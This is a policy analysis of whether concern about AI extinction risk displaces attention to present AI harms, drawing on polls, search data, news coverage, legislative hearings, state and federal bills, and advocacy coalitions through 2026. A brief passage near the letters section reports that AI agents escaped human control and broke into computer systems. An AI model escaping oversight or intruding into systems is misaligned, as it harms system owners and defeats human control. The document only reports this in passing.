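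*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans that tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the respondent had to choose the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw a typical message three or four times, alongside different alternatives.

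Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Those about inequality and mental health did badly, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the score for mental health.

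On this evidence, existential risk competes only weakly for the public's energy. The successful themes were employment and children's safety. Inequality, the theme closest to discrimination, also did poorly, so campaigners against biased welfare software may face more competition from concern about children's safety than from concern about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues want policies that reduce catastrophic risk, and they argue that campaigns on everyday harms could produce them, because testing, audits and liability rules that legislators adopt after a teenager's suicide could later apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that such campaigns might produce only age limits on chatbots. Their survey tested only a few messages, and it did not measure whether hearing about extinction makes people less responsive to messages about jobs. An experiment that showed people the Zurich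 headlines and then made them choose would measure this.

### Polls before and during the surge of 2026

If worry about extinction displaces worry about present harms, polls should show worry about present harms falling as worry about extinction rises. YouGov's polls from the two years after the letter calling for a pause offer little chance to test this, because worry about extinction did not rise. In April 2023, shortly after the letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans whether they were concerned that AI would end the human race, and 46% were. The figure was 43% that November and 37% in March 2025.

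Concern then began to rise again. In June 2025 YouGov found 43% concerned about extinction, up six points in three months. Over the same period the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and concern about dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact rose by about as much. The margin of error was around four points, so each change is weak evidence alone, but all of them were increases. The share of workers who expected job cuts in their own industry had fallen from 48% in August 2024 to 31%.

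Fear for jobs in general has since grown. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In August 2026, the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) described a similar trend. According to TechSpot, 71% of Americans in Pew's survey expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier.

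September 2026 was a much harder test. Heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, and the danger of AI escaping human control became a leading subject of political news. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 38% of them very concerned. YouGov worded its question differently, so these figures do not show that concern had nearly doubled since 2025.

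Concern about more ordinary harms persisted. Quinnipiac University found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. It also found that 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports another poll from late September, by AP-NORC, in which about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a news story on the AP-NORC poll, adds that most adults considered it highly important to limit environmental harm.

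This is fairly strong evidence that the public can worry about more than one AI risk at a time. A small survey by Clearer Thinking, a research group, also supports this. It asked 403 people about 16 possible concerns, and statistical tests suggested that people who worry more about one tend to worry more about the others.

However, polls about work and daily life are a poor guide to concern about discrimination. A truck driver who fears losing his job to AI may never have thought about wrongful arrests. The closest figures come from a YouGov survey on technology in general, in which 83% of Americans were concerned about its effects on personal privacy, 76% about government surveillance and 41% about human extinction. AI ethics therefore has many potential supporters, but a single survey cannot show whether their number is shrinking.

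Political differences offer a better test. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If fear of extinction crowds out concern about bias, liberals' concern about bias should have fallen relative to conservatives' over the same period. A pollster who asked about algorithmic bias in 2023 could repeat the question now and compare the two groups. The comparison would only be suggestive, because other things have changed liberals' views of AI since 2023, including the technology industry's closeness to President Trump.

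### Google searches

A researcher in AI governance made the first serious attempt to test the distraction argument with data in a December 2023 blog post. He disclosed that his work was closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, and complained that people on both sides had asserted their answer without looking at any evidence. The data he examined included Google searches from January 2022 onwards.

Such data are hard to interpret because a big event in AI makes people search for everything about AI at once. The researcher therefore built a causal model in which general interest in AI drives searches about both existential risk and AI ethics topics. After allowing for this shared cause, he treated any remaining link as the effect of interest in existential risk on the topic. The table gives five of his 14 topics. The middle columns show the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in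 interest in existential risk, and the last shows how much searches actually changed after that interest took off in spring 2023. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Search topic | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
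| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

Interest in existential risk increased searches for two topics and reduced them for two others, copyright and "AI ethics"; the intervals for the other ten included zero. Copyright is a poor measure because most people who search for it are not thinking about AI. The small loss for "AI ethics" matters more because it is the search term closest to what critics say is being neglected. Searches for it still rose by a full standard deviation. If the model is right, talk of extinction crowded out some interest in AI ethics, but only enough to make that rise slightly smaller.

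The model is probably wrong, as the researcher himself said. It assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affects both kinds of search. If the main copyright lawsuits against AI companies happened to arrive after the wave of extinction stories had passed, the model would wrongly count the gap as distraction. He checked the model by testing whether interest in existential risk increased searches for well-known AI safety figures. It did for most of them, but by only 0.1 standard deviations for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called in Time that spring for AI development to be shut down. The model found a larger benefit for the Algorithmic Justice League than for Yudkowsky, so it cannot be measuring either very well.

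The researcher also counted Twitter followers. AI ethics advocates seemed to gain them faster during and after the spring of 2023 than before, and Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily Bender each had a sudden jump. This is some evidence for agenda expansion, though perhaps a limited kind. Reporters who cover a warning of extinction need someone to disagree with it, so these advocates become better known as critics of such warnings. Their new followers may have learned more about that dispute than about present harms, such as those from facial recognition.

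The researcher, though on the side of AI safety himself, thought a comparison with environmentalism did little to support it. Defenders of AI safety sometimes point out that nobody accuses people who worry about runaway climate change of distracting the public from overfishing. But hardly any environmentalists care about present damage and dismiss future damage, he argued, whereas many people in AI ethics do dismiss the risk of extinction. He added that air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, might well deserve some of the attention that climate change receives. An expert he cited thought climate change had not been a distraction, since rich countries took it up after bringing their air pollution under control and poor countries never forgot theirs. But pollution could have fallen even faster without climate change on the agenda. He concluded that each case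 has to be examined separately.

Later search data suggest that extinction has not held the public's interest. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a very low level when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023, and the Bletchley summit had little effect. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked far higher in August 2025, after news reports on the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", previously near zero, and "AI extinction" rose at the same time. A present harm apparently drew attention to the catastrophic one. This is the "one-way attraction" found in older research on the news media, though AI ethics advocates might have hoped that attention to catastrophic risk would draw attention to present harms instead.

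### Newspapers

News coverage is a better place to look for crowding out than public opinion, because space and reporters' time are limited. But the total space given to AI has grown enormously. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage before and after November 2022 and concludes that almost any topic related to AI would have taken up more space afterwards. It also finds that the tone became more cautious, and even alarmist. So the amount of coverage of present harms very probably rose, even if its share of AI coverage fell.

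Present harms' share of attention may not have fallen much either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the risks in AI news from 27 countries into six categories. Risks to society were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of environmental ones. If existential risk takes up so little of the coverage, it cannot have displaced much of the rest, although a few prominent stories may influence politicians more than their number suggests.

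The most useful study for timing is *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), by Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues. They searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion articles mentioning AI between January 2000 and October 2023. They found 318, of which 74 were really about AI, and three of the researchers read and classified the articles. Thirty-one were about short-term risks, such as racial bias in police face recognition, 11 were about long-term or existential risks, and 32 made no central argument about risk. From January 2023, articles on short-term risk increased the most, while those on long-term risk increased modestly.

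Agenda expansion predicts this pattern, but ChatGPT alone could have caused it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes the same point about the investment in AI that some critics blame on talk of extinction. Also, unlike news, opinion articles let people who thought the extinction warnings were overblown respond by writing about present harms. One of the Swedish articles, whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", was by a co-author of the study, though another member of the team classified it. An article like that adds to the count for short-term risk because of the alarm, whereas a distraction would lower that count.

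### Politicians and committees

None of this evidence is directly about legislators, and it is unclear how far they follow the public. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research suggesting that US state legislators respond strongly to public opinion, but also a Swedish study in which voters followed the parties' views on computers and robots during the 1980s and 1990s. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions mostly decide policy when the public ranks an issue low, and people in their 2025 surveys of five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. If they are right, the public's ability to worry about everything at once is poor evidence about committee chairs, who cannot do so. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly accepts the Zurich experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but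 treats whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted as an open question.

Politicians' statements give little support to the distraction argument. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 articles in the Swedish sample, and none of those 14 was about long-term risk. In Britain, a House of Lords committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee named cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. Legislators who have heard the distraction argument can try to resist distraction, though the committee's list leaves out discrimination.

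*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines debates on AI and work in 33 parliaments. Job displacement and lost income made up 53.1% of what members said about threats. When members discussed regulation, 36.1% of the content was about copyright and the protection of creative work, while 13.0% was about algorithmic management of workers, human oversight and platform work combined. Because the study covers only work, it cannot compare attention to present harms with attention to extinction. But it does show that workplace surveillance, a central concern of AI ethics, gets little parliamentary attention, and less than other worries about jobs, even when extinction is left out of the comparison.

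*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Two hearings were about specific present harms, to journalism and to elections. The others had general titles, such as *Principles for Regulation*, that could cover either agenda. The study examines beliefs that witnesses shared and does not compare these hearings with earlier ones. No published study appears to have measured how much time congressional committees gave to each kind of AI risk before and after 2023.

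### How to settle the question for legislators

Researchers could make that count from existing records. They would divide the transcripts of every hearing the relevant committees held from, say, 2019 to 2026 into present harms from AI, catastrophic risk, other AI subjects and everything else. The coders should not know the dates of the hearings. Counting minutes or words would be better than counting hearings, since a witness at a hearing on national security may spend half the time on bias.

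Such a count would still not separate the effect of the extinction warnings from that of ChatGPT, because they arrived together. An experiment could. American state legislatures have more than 7,000 members, and researchers could randomly offer each member's office a briefing on catastrophic risk, on present harms or on AI in general. Over the next session, they would record the bills that members sponsored, the questions they asked in hearings and the meetings they accepted. If the offices offered the catastrophic risk briefing did less about present harms than those offered the general one, the cause would be the talk of catastrophe and not interest in AI. If they did more, that would support agenda expansion.

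The experiment would need to be large. Suppose one office in ten would normally sponsor a bill on present harms. With 1,000 offices in each group, researchers could reliably detect a fall from 10% to about 6%, but would probably miss a fall to 8%. They would also miss displacement above the level of an office, since a committee chair sets one calendar for all the members. To measure that, they would have to assign briefings to whole chambers, and the 50 states have only 99 chambers. An experiment with 33 chambers in each group could detect only a very large effect.

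Committee calendars may provide more evidence in the meantime. Staff plan hearings weeks in advance, so when the surge came in September 2026, many committees had already made plans. If a committee replaced a scheduled session on hiring software with one on loss of control, its staff's correspondence would show the displacement directly. Members of Congress usually spend October of an election year campaigning, so the first calendars worth checking are those for early 2027, along with the lists of hearings that members requested but did not get.

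## Do the two agendas compete for space in legislation?

Bills and laws are better documented than committee time, so they are a more direct test of whether rules against catastrophic risk displace rules against present harms. One law can include both kinds of rules. The EU AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. American lawmakers have mostly written separate bills, which makes it easier to see which kind passes.

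### One executive order for both

The main American exception was President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. Its safety provisions required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model known at the time, and to share the results of their safety tests. Its civil rights provisions required agencies to address discrimination by algorithms in housing, federal benefits and hiring by federal contractors. RAND, whose funders included Open Philanthropy, had supplied analysis for the order, but the order still included the civil rights provisions.

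However, an executive order can easily include both agendas, because a president needs no votes to issue one and so has little reason to drop one community's provisions to save the other's.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending both sets of provisions. The 2024 Republican platform had promised this, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI. Sharing a document with AI ethics may therefore have hurt AI safety, since Republicans might have objected less to a bare requirement to report safety tests. But the new administration opposed most regulation of AI companies. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), a lawyer who works on AI safety recalls that for months the administration dealt with the national security risks of AI mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

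Since then the safety agenda has recovered a little. In early June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of the most capable new AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock attributes the change mostly to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks alarmed officials that April. The civil rights agenda has not recovered. The administration has been trying to abolish disparate impact liability, which lets people sue over a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group even if they cannot prove intent. But officials were hostile to civil rights rules for AI well before they became interested in safety, so their interest in safety can hardly have caused that hostility.

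### Safety laws and ethics laws in the states

States have passed far more AI laws than Congress has. These are some of the best-known bills of both kinds:

| Bill | Subject | Main backers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | Discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Senator Robert Rodriguez; consumer, labour and civil rights groups | Signed May 2024, then delayed and replaced |
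| California AB 2930 | Much the same as Colorado's | Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | Shelved August 2024 |
| California SB 1047 | Safety precautions for the most expensive models | Senator Scott Wiener; Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security Project Action | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Wiener; Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Economic Security Project's Californian arm | Signed September 2025 |
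| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots, especially their effects on children and suicidal users | Senator Steve Padilla | Signed October 2025 |
| California SB 7 | Software that disciplines or dismisses workers | Senator Jerry McNerney; California Labor Federation | Vetoed October 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports | Assemblymember Alex Bores, Senator Andrew Gounardes; AI safety groups | Signed December 2025 |

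In 2024 California's legislature considered a major AI safety bill, SB 1047, and a major AI ethics bill, AB 2930, and neither became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models without considering whether they were used for critical decisions or in high-risk settings. AB 2930 would have regulated such decisions, but Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced it, had shelved it a month before the veto, after the state Senate narrowed it to employment decisions. Newsom rejected the safety bill with an argument that AI ethics advocates often make, but his veto did not lead to an AI ethics law.

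The strongest example of possible displacement comes from the following year. Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025 and two weeks later vetoed SB 7, which unions wanted. Signing one prominent AI law may have made it easier for him to refuse another. But he signed the chatbot bill on the same day he vetoed SB 7, and that October new state regulations began applying California's employment discrimination law to automated hiring systems. Employers' groups had opposed SB 7, and Newsom considered it too broad. No AI safety group is known to have worked against it.

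A simpler explanation is that SB 7 would have affected far more businesses than SB 53. SB 53 imposes light duties on a handful of very large companies. Bullock points out that Elon Musk's xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones description of its approach to risk, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. SB 7 would have applied to almost any employer that used software to manage its staff, which made thousands of businesses potential opponents regardless of what legislators thought about extinction.

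Colorado's experience also fits this explanation. Its AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and businesses lobbied to weaken it. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and more business-friendly. The original act is the closest of the laws in the table to what AI ethics groups want, so its replacement was a serious loss. But Colorado had no frontier safety law that could have displaced it. Only California, New York and Illinois had one by mid-2026.

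Illinois has passed both ethics and safety laws. In 2024 it amended its Human Rights Act to stop employers from using AI that discriminates, and in 2026 it passed SB 315, which adds independent audits to rules like those in SB 53. New York City had required bias audits of hiring software for more than two years when the state adopted the RAISE Act. If safety laws used up legislators' willingness to regulate AI, the effect should have been visible in these places, though it could still appear in later sessions.

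A count of all AI bills by type would be better evidence than a few prominent examples, but existing trackers mostly sort bills by subject or progress, and none seems to separate present harms from catastrophic risk. A count would also need careful interpretation, because some AI bills fit neither agenda. The law firm Steptoe's federal tracker (2026), for example, lists the AI Civil Rights Act alongside bills on deceptive election advertising and a bill on Medicare payments for algorithms, which belongs to neither. The tracker also records that in January 2026 the Senate passed a bill letting victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 had already made it a crime to publish such images without consent. So Congress can still pass laws against present harms, at least when the victims are easy to sympathise with and few companies object, though bills on discrimination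 have had much less success.

### The ten-year moratorium

Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, threatens the state laws of both communities. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Senate Commerce Committee then revised the proposal to make states choose between regulating AI and receiving federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from the bill.

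Almost every kind of advocacy group opposed the moratorium. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), a coalition of more than 240 organisations, sent senators a letter against it that June with 59 other groups. The other signatories included the ACLU, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law; technology groups such as CDT and the Electronic Privacy Information Center; and unions representing service, communications and food workers. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, also opposed the moratorium. On the AI safety side, so did the Future of Life Institute, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which is led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson.

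No AI safety group signed the civil rights letter, and its signatories did not mention catastrophic risk. They warned of losing the Colorado AI Act, laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that require testing or accuracy standards for facial recognition, and laws in three states on disclosing AI in political advertisements. A Senate Commerce Committee list of threatened laws also includes the Colorado AI Act, along with California rules on training data and on labelling AI-generated content.

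No state had yet enacted a frontier safety law when the Senate voted, so the existing laws at risk belonged mostly to the AI ethics agenda, while AI safety groups were defending bills they still hoped to pass, including SB 53. Those groups could have offered to accept a ban on other state AI laws in return for a safety exemption, but no such offer is known. Even without a joint campaign, each side helped to protect the other's chances of passing or keeping state laws.

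Both communities had less support than the vote suggests. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Ted Cruz, its main supporter, but withdrew from the deal the day before the vote. Her main concerns were protecting children and preserving a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians. After the compromise failed, even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. Blackburn's concerns probably did more to change the outcome than concerns about algorithmic discrimination or human extinction.

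Supporters of preemption soon tried several times to attach it to the annual defence bill and failed each time, as Maya Wiley recalled in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Leadership Conference Denounces Executive Order Blocking State and Local AI Laws* (2025). Wiley was responding to an order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025, which criticised Colorado's law by name. Federal officials were treating safety and discrimination laws as one problem. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt both kinds of restriction, and state legislators objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

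### The trade in the June 2026 draft

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have given AI safety groups much of what they wanted from the federal government. In exchange, it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

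The safety duties would apply to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have to publish and follow plans for dealing with catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They would also have to report serious incidents, submit to audits, and hire a licensed private organisation to judge whether their precautions were good enough. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that succeeded the AI Safety Institute, would run the system with $100 million a year, up from its current $15 million.

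Besides catastrophic risk, the 269-page draft covered workforce training, AI literacy in schools and cybersecurity. But it contained no new protections against algorithmic discrimination comparable to those in the AI Civil Rights Act.

The bar on state laws covered any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development included setting a model's training objectives, training or fine-tuning it, and deciding before release whether it was safe enough. Laws on what happens after release would survive, as would general laws that happen to apply to AI. In the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), her staff named only five state laws that the draft would replace or override. Bullock thought that courts would find many more:

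| State law | Trahan's office | Bullock |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Replaced by a federal version that state attorneys general could enforce | Preempted |
| California AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Preempted | Almost certainly preempted |
| California SB 942, on watermarks for AI content | Partly preempted | Not discussed |
| Colorado SB 189, successor to the Colorado AI Act | Not named | Almost certainly preempted |
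| Some California privacy rules on automated decisions | Not named | Almost certainly preempted |
| Texas's AI law, which bans developing AI to make child sexual abuse material, among other things | Not named | Almost certainly preempted |
| Chatbot laws for children, such as Idaho's | Not named; laws on deployment would survive | Uncertain |
| General civil rights, labour and consumer privacy laws | Preserved | Preserved |

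The disagreement is about the word "specifically". On a narrow reading, the draft overrides only laws that openly regulate the training and testing of models. Bullock expected judges to look instead at what a law does in practice. He cited a Supreme Court case about a Californian ban on selling certain pig meat. Federal law stopped states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the court struck down the sales ban because in practice it regulated them. By the same reasoning, a state rule on what a chatbot may say to a child could count as regulating development if a company can comply only by retraining the model.

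More than 130 signatories made a similar argument in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders. For example, they said, if a state banned an algorithm from denying loans on the basis of race, the company might have to change how it trains the algorithm, and would then claim that the state was regulating development. The signatories also worried that state attorneys general who might win such a case could not afford years of litigation against very rich companies.

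If Bullock was right, people in Colorado would have lost rules on automated decisions in exchange for national rules on bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The trade is the closest thing on record to what critics in AI ethics fear. Concern about catastrophic risk seems to have helped bring it about. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, and Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos had motivated her to join him.

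But most of the people who wanted the trade were not AI safety advocates. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which offered states essentially nothing in return. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, and Carson called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026) objected that the draft would freeze state laws protecting children, workers and consumers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, welcomed the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it, partly because states had done more than the draft would for child safety and consumer protection.

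AI ethics groups were also unhappy with the draft. AI Now and Data & Society signed the Demand Progress letter, as did large unions, parents' groups and the Alliance for Secure AI. The signatories accepted that the draft contained some worthwhile proposals but dismissed everything except the preemption as "wrapping". In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026), Ben Winters expected the draft to let AI companies do as they liked while often preventing states from protecting people. Industry groups had their own objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

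Both camps opposed the draft, but a narrower version might divide them. Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, but called it the best federal plan for frontier safety so far. He predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support, or at least stop opposing, a version that clearly overrode only state frontier safety laws. AI ethics groups had much less reason to accept that version, because it offered them no new federal protection in return.

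### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced something close to it, the FRONTIER Act, which revised the draft's sections on frontier models. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports, but would still let them regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The bill was aimed at the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

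Colorado's SB 189 would therefore probably survive, because it concerns decisions about people's lives rather than catastrophic risk. A federal law would replace state AI safety laws, while state ethics laws would remain in force. The change suggests that opposition to the June draft worked, and it is strong evidence that a federal safety law does not have to override state ethics laws.

The new safety rules were also stronger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could initially last up to 45 days, and disobeying it could bring fines of up to $10 million a day. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent spending on AI development would have to have an outside organisation continuously assess their precautions. Smaller frontier developers would have fewer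 duties, and a company that only used someone else's model to screen job applicants would have none.

Many AI safety experts were enthusiastic about the FRONTIER Act. In *What They're Saying*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode's Nathan Calvin thought it was meaningfully better than the draft, but that important issues remained. An institute that works on AI auditing wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI was less satisfied, judging by the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill.

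Trahan's office did not quote any civil rights organisations. A week before the bill appeared, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) and 29 other groups had sent different demands to House Democrats' commission on AI. They wanted mandatory bias tests with independent audits, a right for individuals to sue, disparate impact liability for both developers and users of AI, help for workers who lose their jobs, and no preemption at all. They cited a poll in which 75% of people wanted companies to prove that the AI they use to decide on jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate.

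Adding these demands to the FRONTIER Act could lose the bill more votes than it gains. The bill needs Republicans, and a Republican administration is trying to abolish the liability that the Leadership Conference wants to write into law. AI ethics and AI safety may compete here, because sponsors who want to pass a safety law have a reason to leave civil rights out. But this doesn't show that the safety provisions took the place of civil rights ones, since a bill with only the Leadership Conference's demands would face the same Republican opposition and have fewer other supporters.

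The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. It had apparently not left committee by early December. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a relatively weak one on electricity costs. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Civil Rights Act will each lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless passed before then.

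### The September letter to the Senate

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, about the AI framework that senators were drafting. They made three main requests in the letter, which ARI (2026) published. The government should set binding safety standards for advanced AI instead of leaving this to companies. It should also require independent expert evaluation of models and of how companies develop them. And Congress should set a minimum that states remain free to exceed.

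The signatories fall into several groups:

- AI safety: ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project;
- consumer, democracy and technology policy: Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Demand Progress Action, Economic Security Project Action, Issue One, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the Tech Oversight Project;
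- children and families: Common Sense Media, Design It For Us and the Institute for Family Studies;
- others: CommonDefense.us and Humans in Control.

The individuals included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor and a target of election spending by the AI industry.

In 2023 a one-sentence statement about extinction had started a public quarrel. Now Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause were willing to sign a warning of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Incidents that summer, in which AI agents escaped human control and broke into computer systems, probably made the claim easier to accept. None of the three groups had to abandon its other work to sign.

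However, no major civil rights organisation signed. The ACLU, the NAACP, the Lawyers' Committee, UnidosUS and the Leadership Conference had signed the 2025 letter against the moratorium, but not this one. AI Now, Data & Society, CDT and the large unions did not sign either. The organisers may not have asked these groups, or may have wanted a short list, so their absence does not prove that they refused. There is also an indirect link through Common Cause, whose president sits on the Leadership Conference's board.

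Comparing the four letters shows how the coalition varied with the subject:

| Letter | Organisations | AI safety groups | Discrimination | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, against the moratorium | 60 | None | Yes | No |
| June 2026, against the Great American AI Act | Over 130 signatories | At least 1 | Yes | Yes |
| July 2026, to the House Democrats' commission | 30 | 1 | Yes | No |
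| September 2026, to Senate leaders | 20 | At least 7 | No | Yes |

The letter against preemption drew the broadest range of signatories, who could object to the same clause without agreeing on what a federal law should contain. When they had to propose a federal law, each community wrote its own list of proposals. Only ARI, Demand Progress Action and Public Citizen signed both the July and September letters.

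On federal standards, the September coalition adopted AI safety's priorities. The signatories called their three requests a minimum and said that whistleblowers and child safety on chatbots also deserved attention. They did not mention discrimination, surveillance or workers' rights. The consumer and democracy groups endorsed AI safety's main demand but received no federal commitment on present harms beyond the brief mention of children.

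The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding to federal rules on transparency about catastrophic risk. ARI and its allies took a firm position against such a bar. If the Senate agreed, this would protect state AI safety laws, as well as Colorado's rules on automated decisions and Illinois's on hiring. Civil rights groups that reject talk of extinction would benefit too, but people in states without such laws would not.

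The standards could be more useful to AI ethics than the letter suggests. A federal office that licenses auditors to examine a model for dangerous abilities would have some of the staff and legal powers needed to examine it for bias. Bullock similarly argues that the government should start building expertise on catastrophic risk before it needs stricter rules. But a regulator with authority only over catastrophic risk could not investigate a discriminatory hiring program, however expert its staff. Congress would have to add that authority. ARI, Demand Progress Action and Public Citizen, which have already endorsed both lists of demands, are the groups best placed to ask for it.

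## How does money from AI companies and elections change the contest?

Advocates of AI ethics and AI safety both want governments to restrict AI companies, which can spend far more on lobbying than either group. But the companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic pays for campaigns in favour of AI safety laws, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has paid for a campaign to replace state AI laws with a light-touch national law.

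### Company lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

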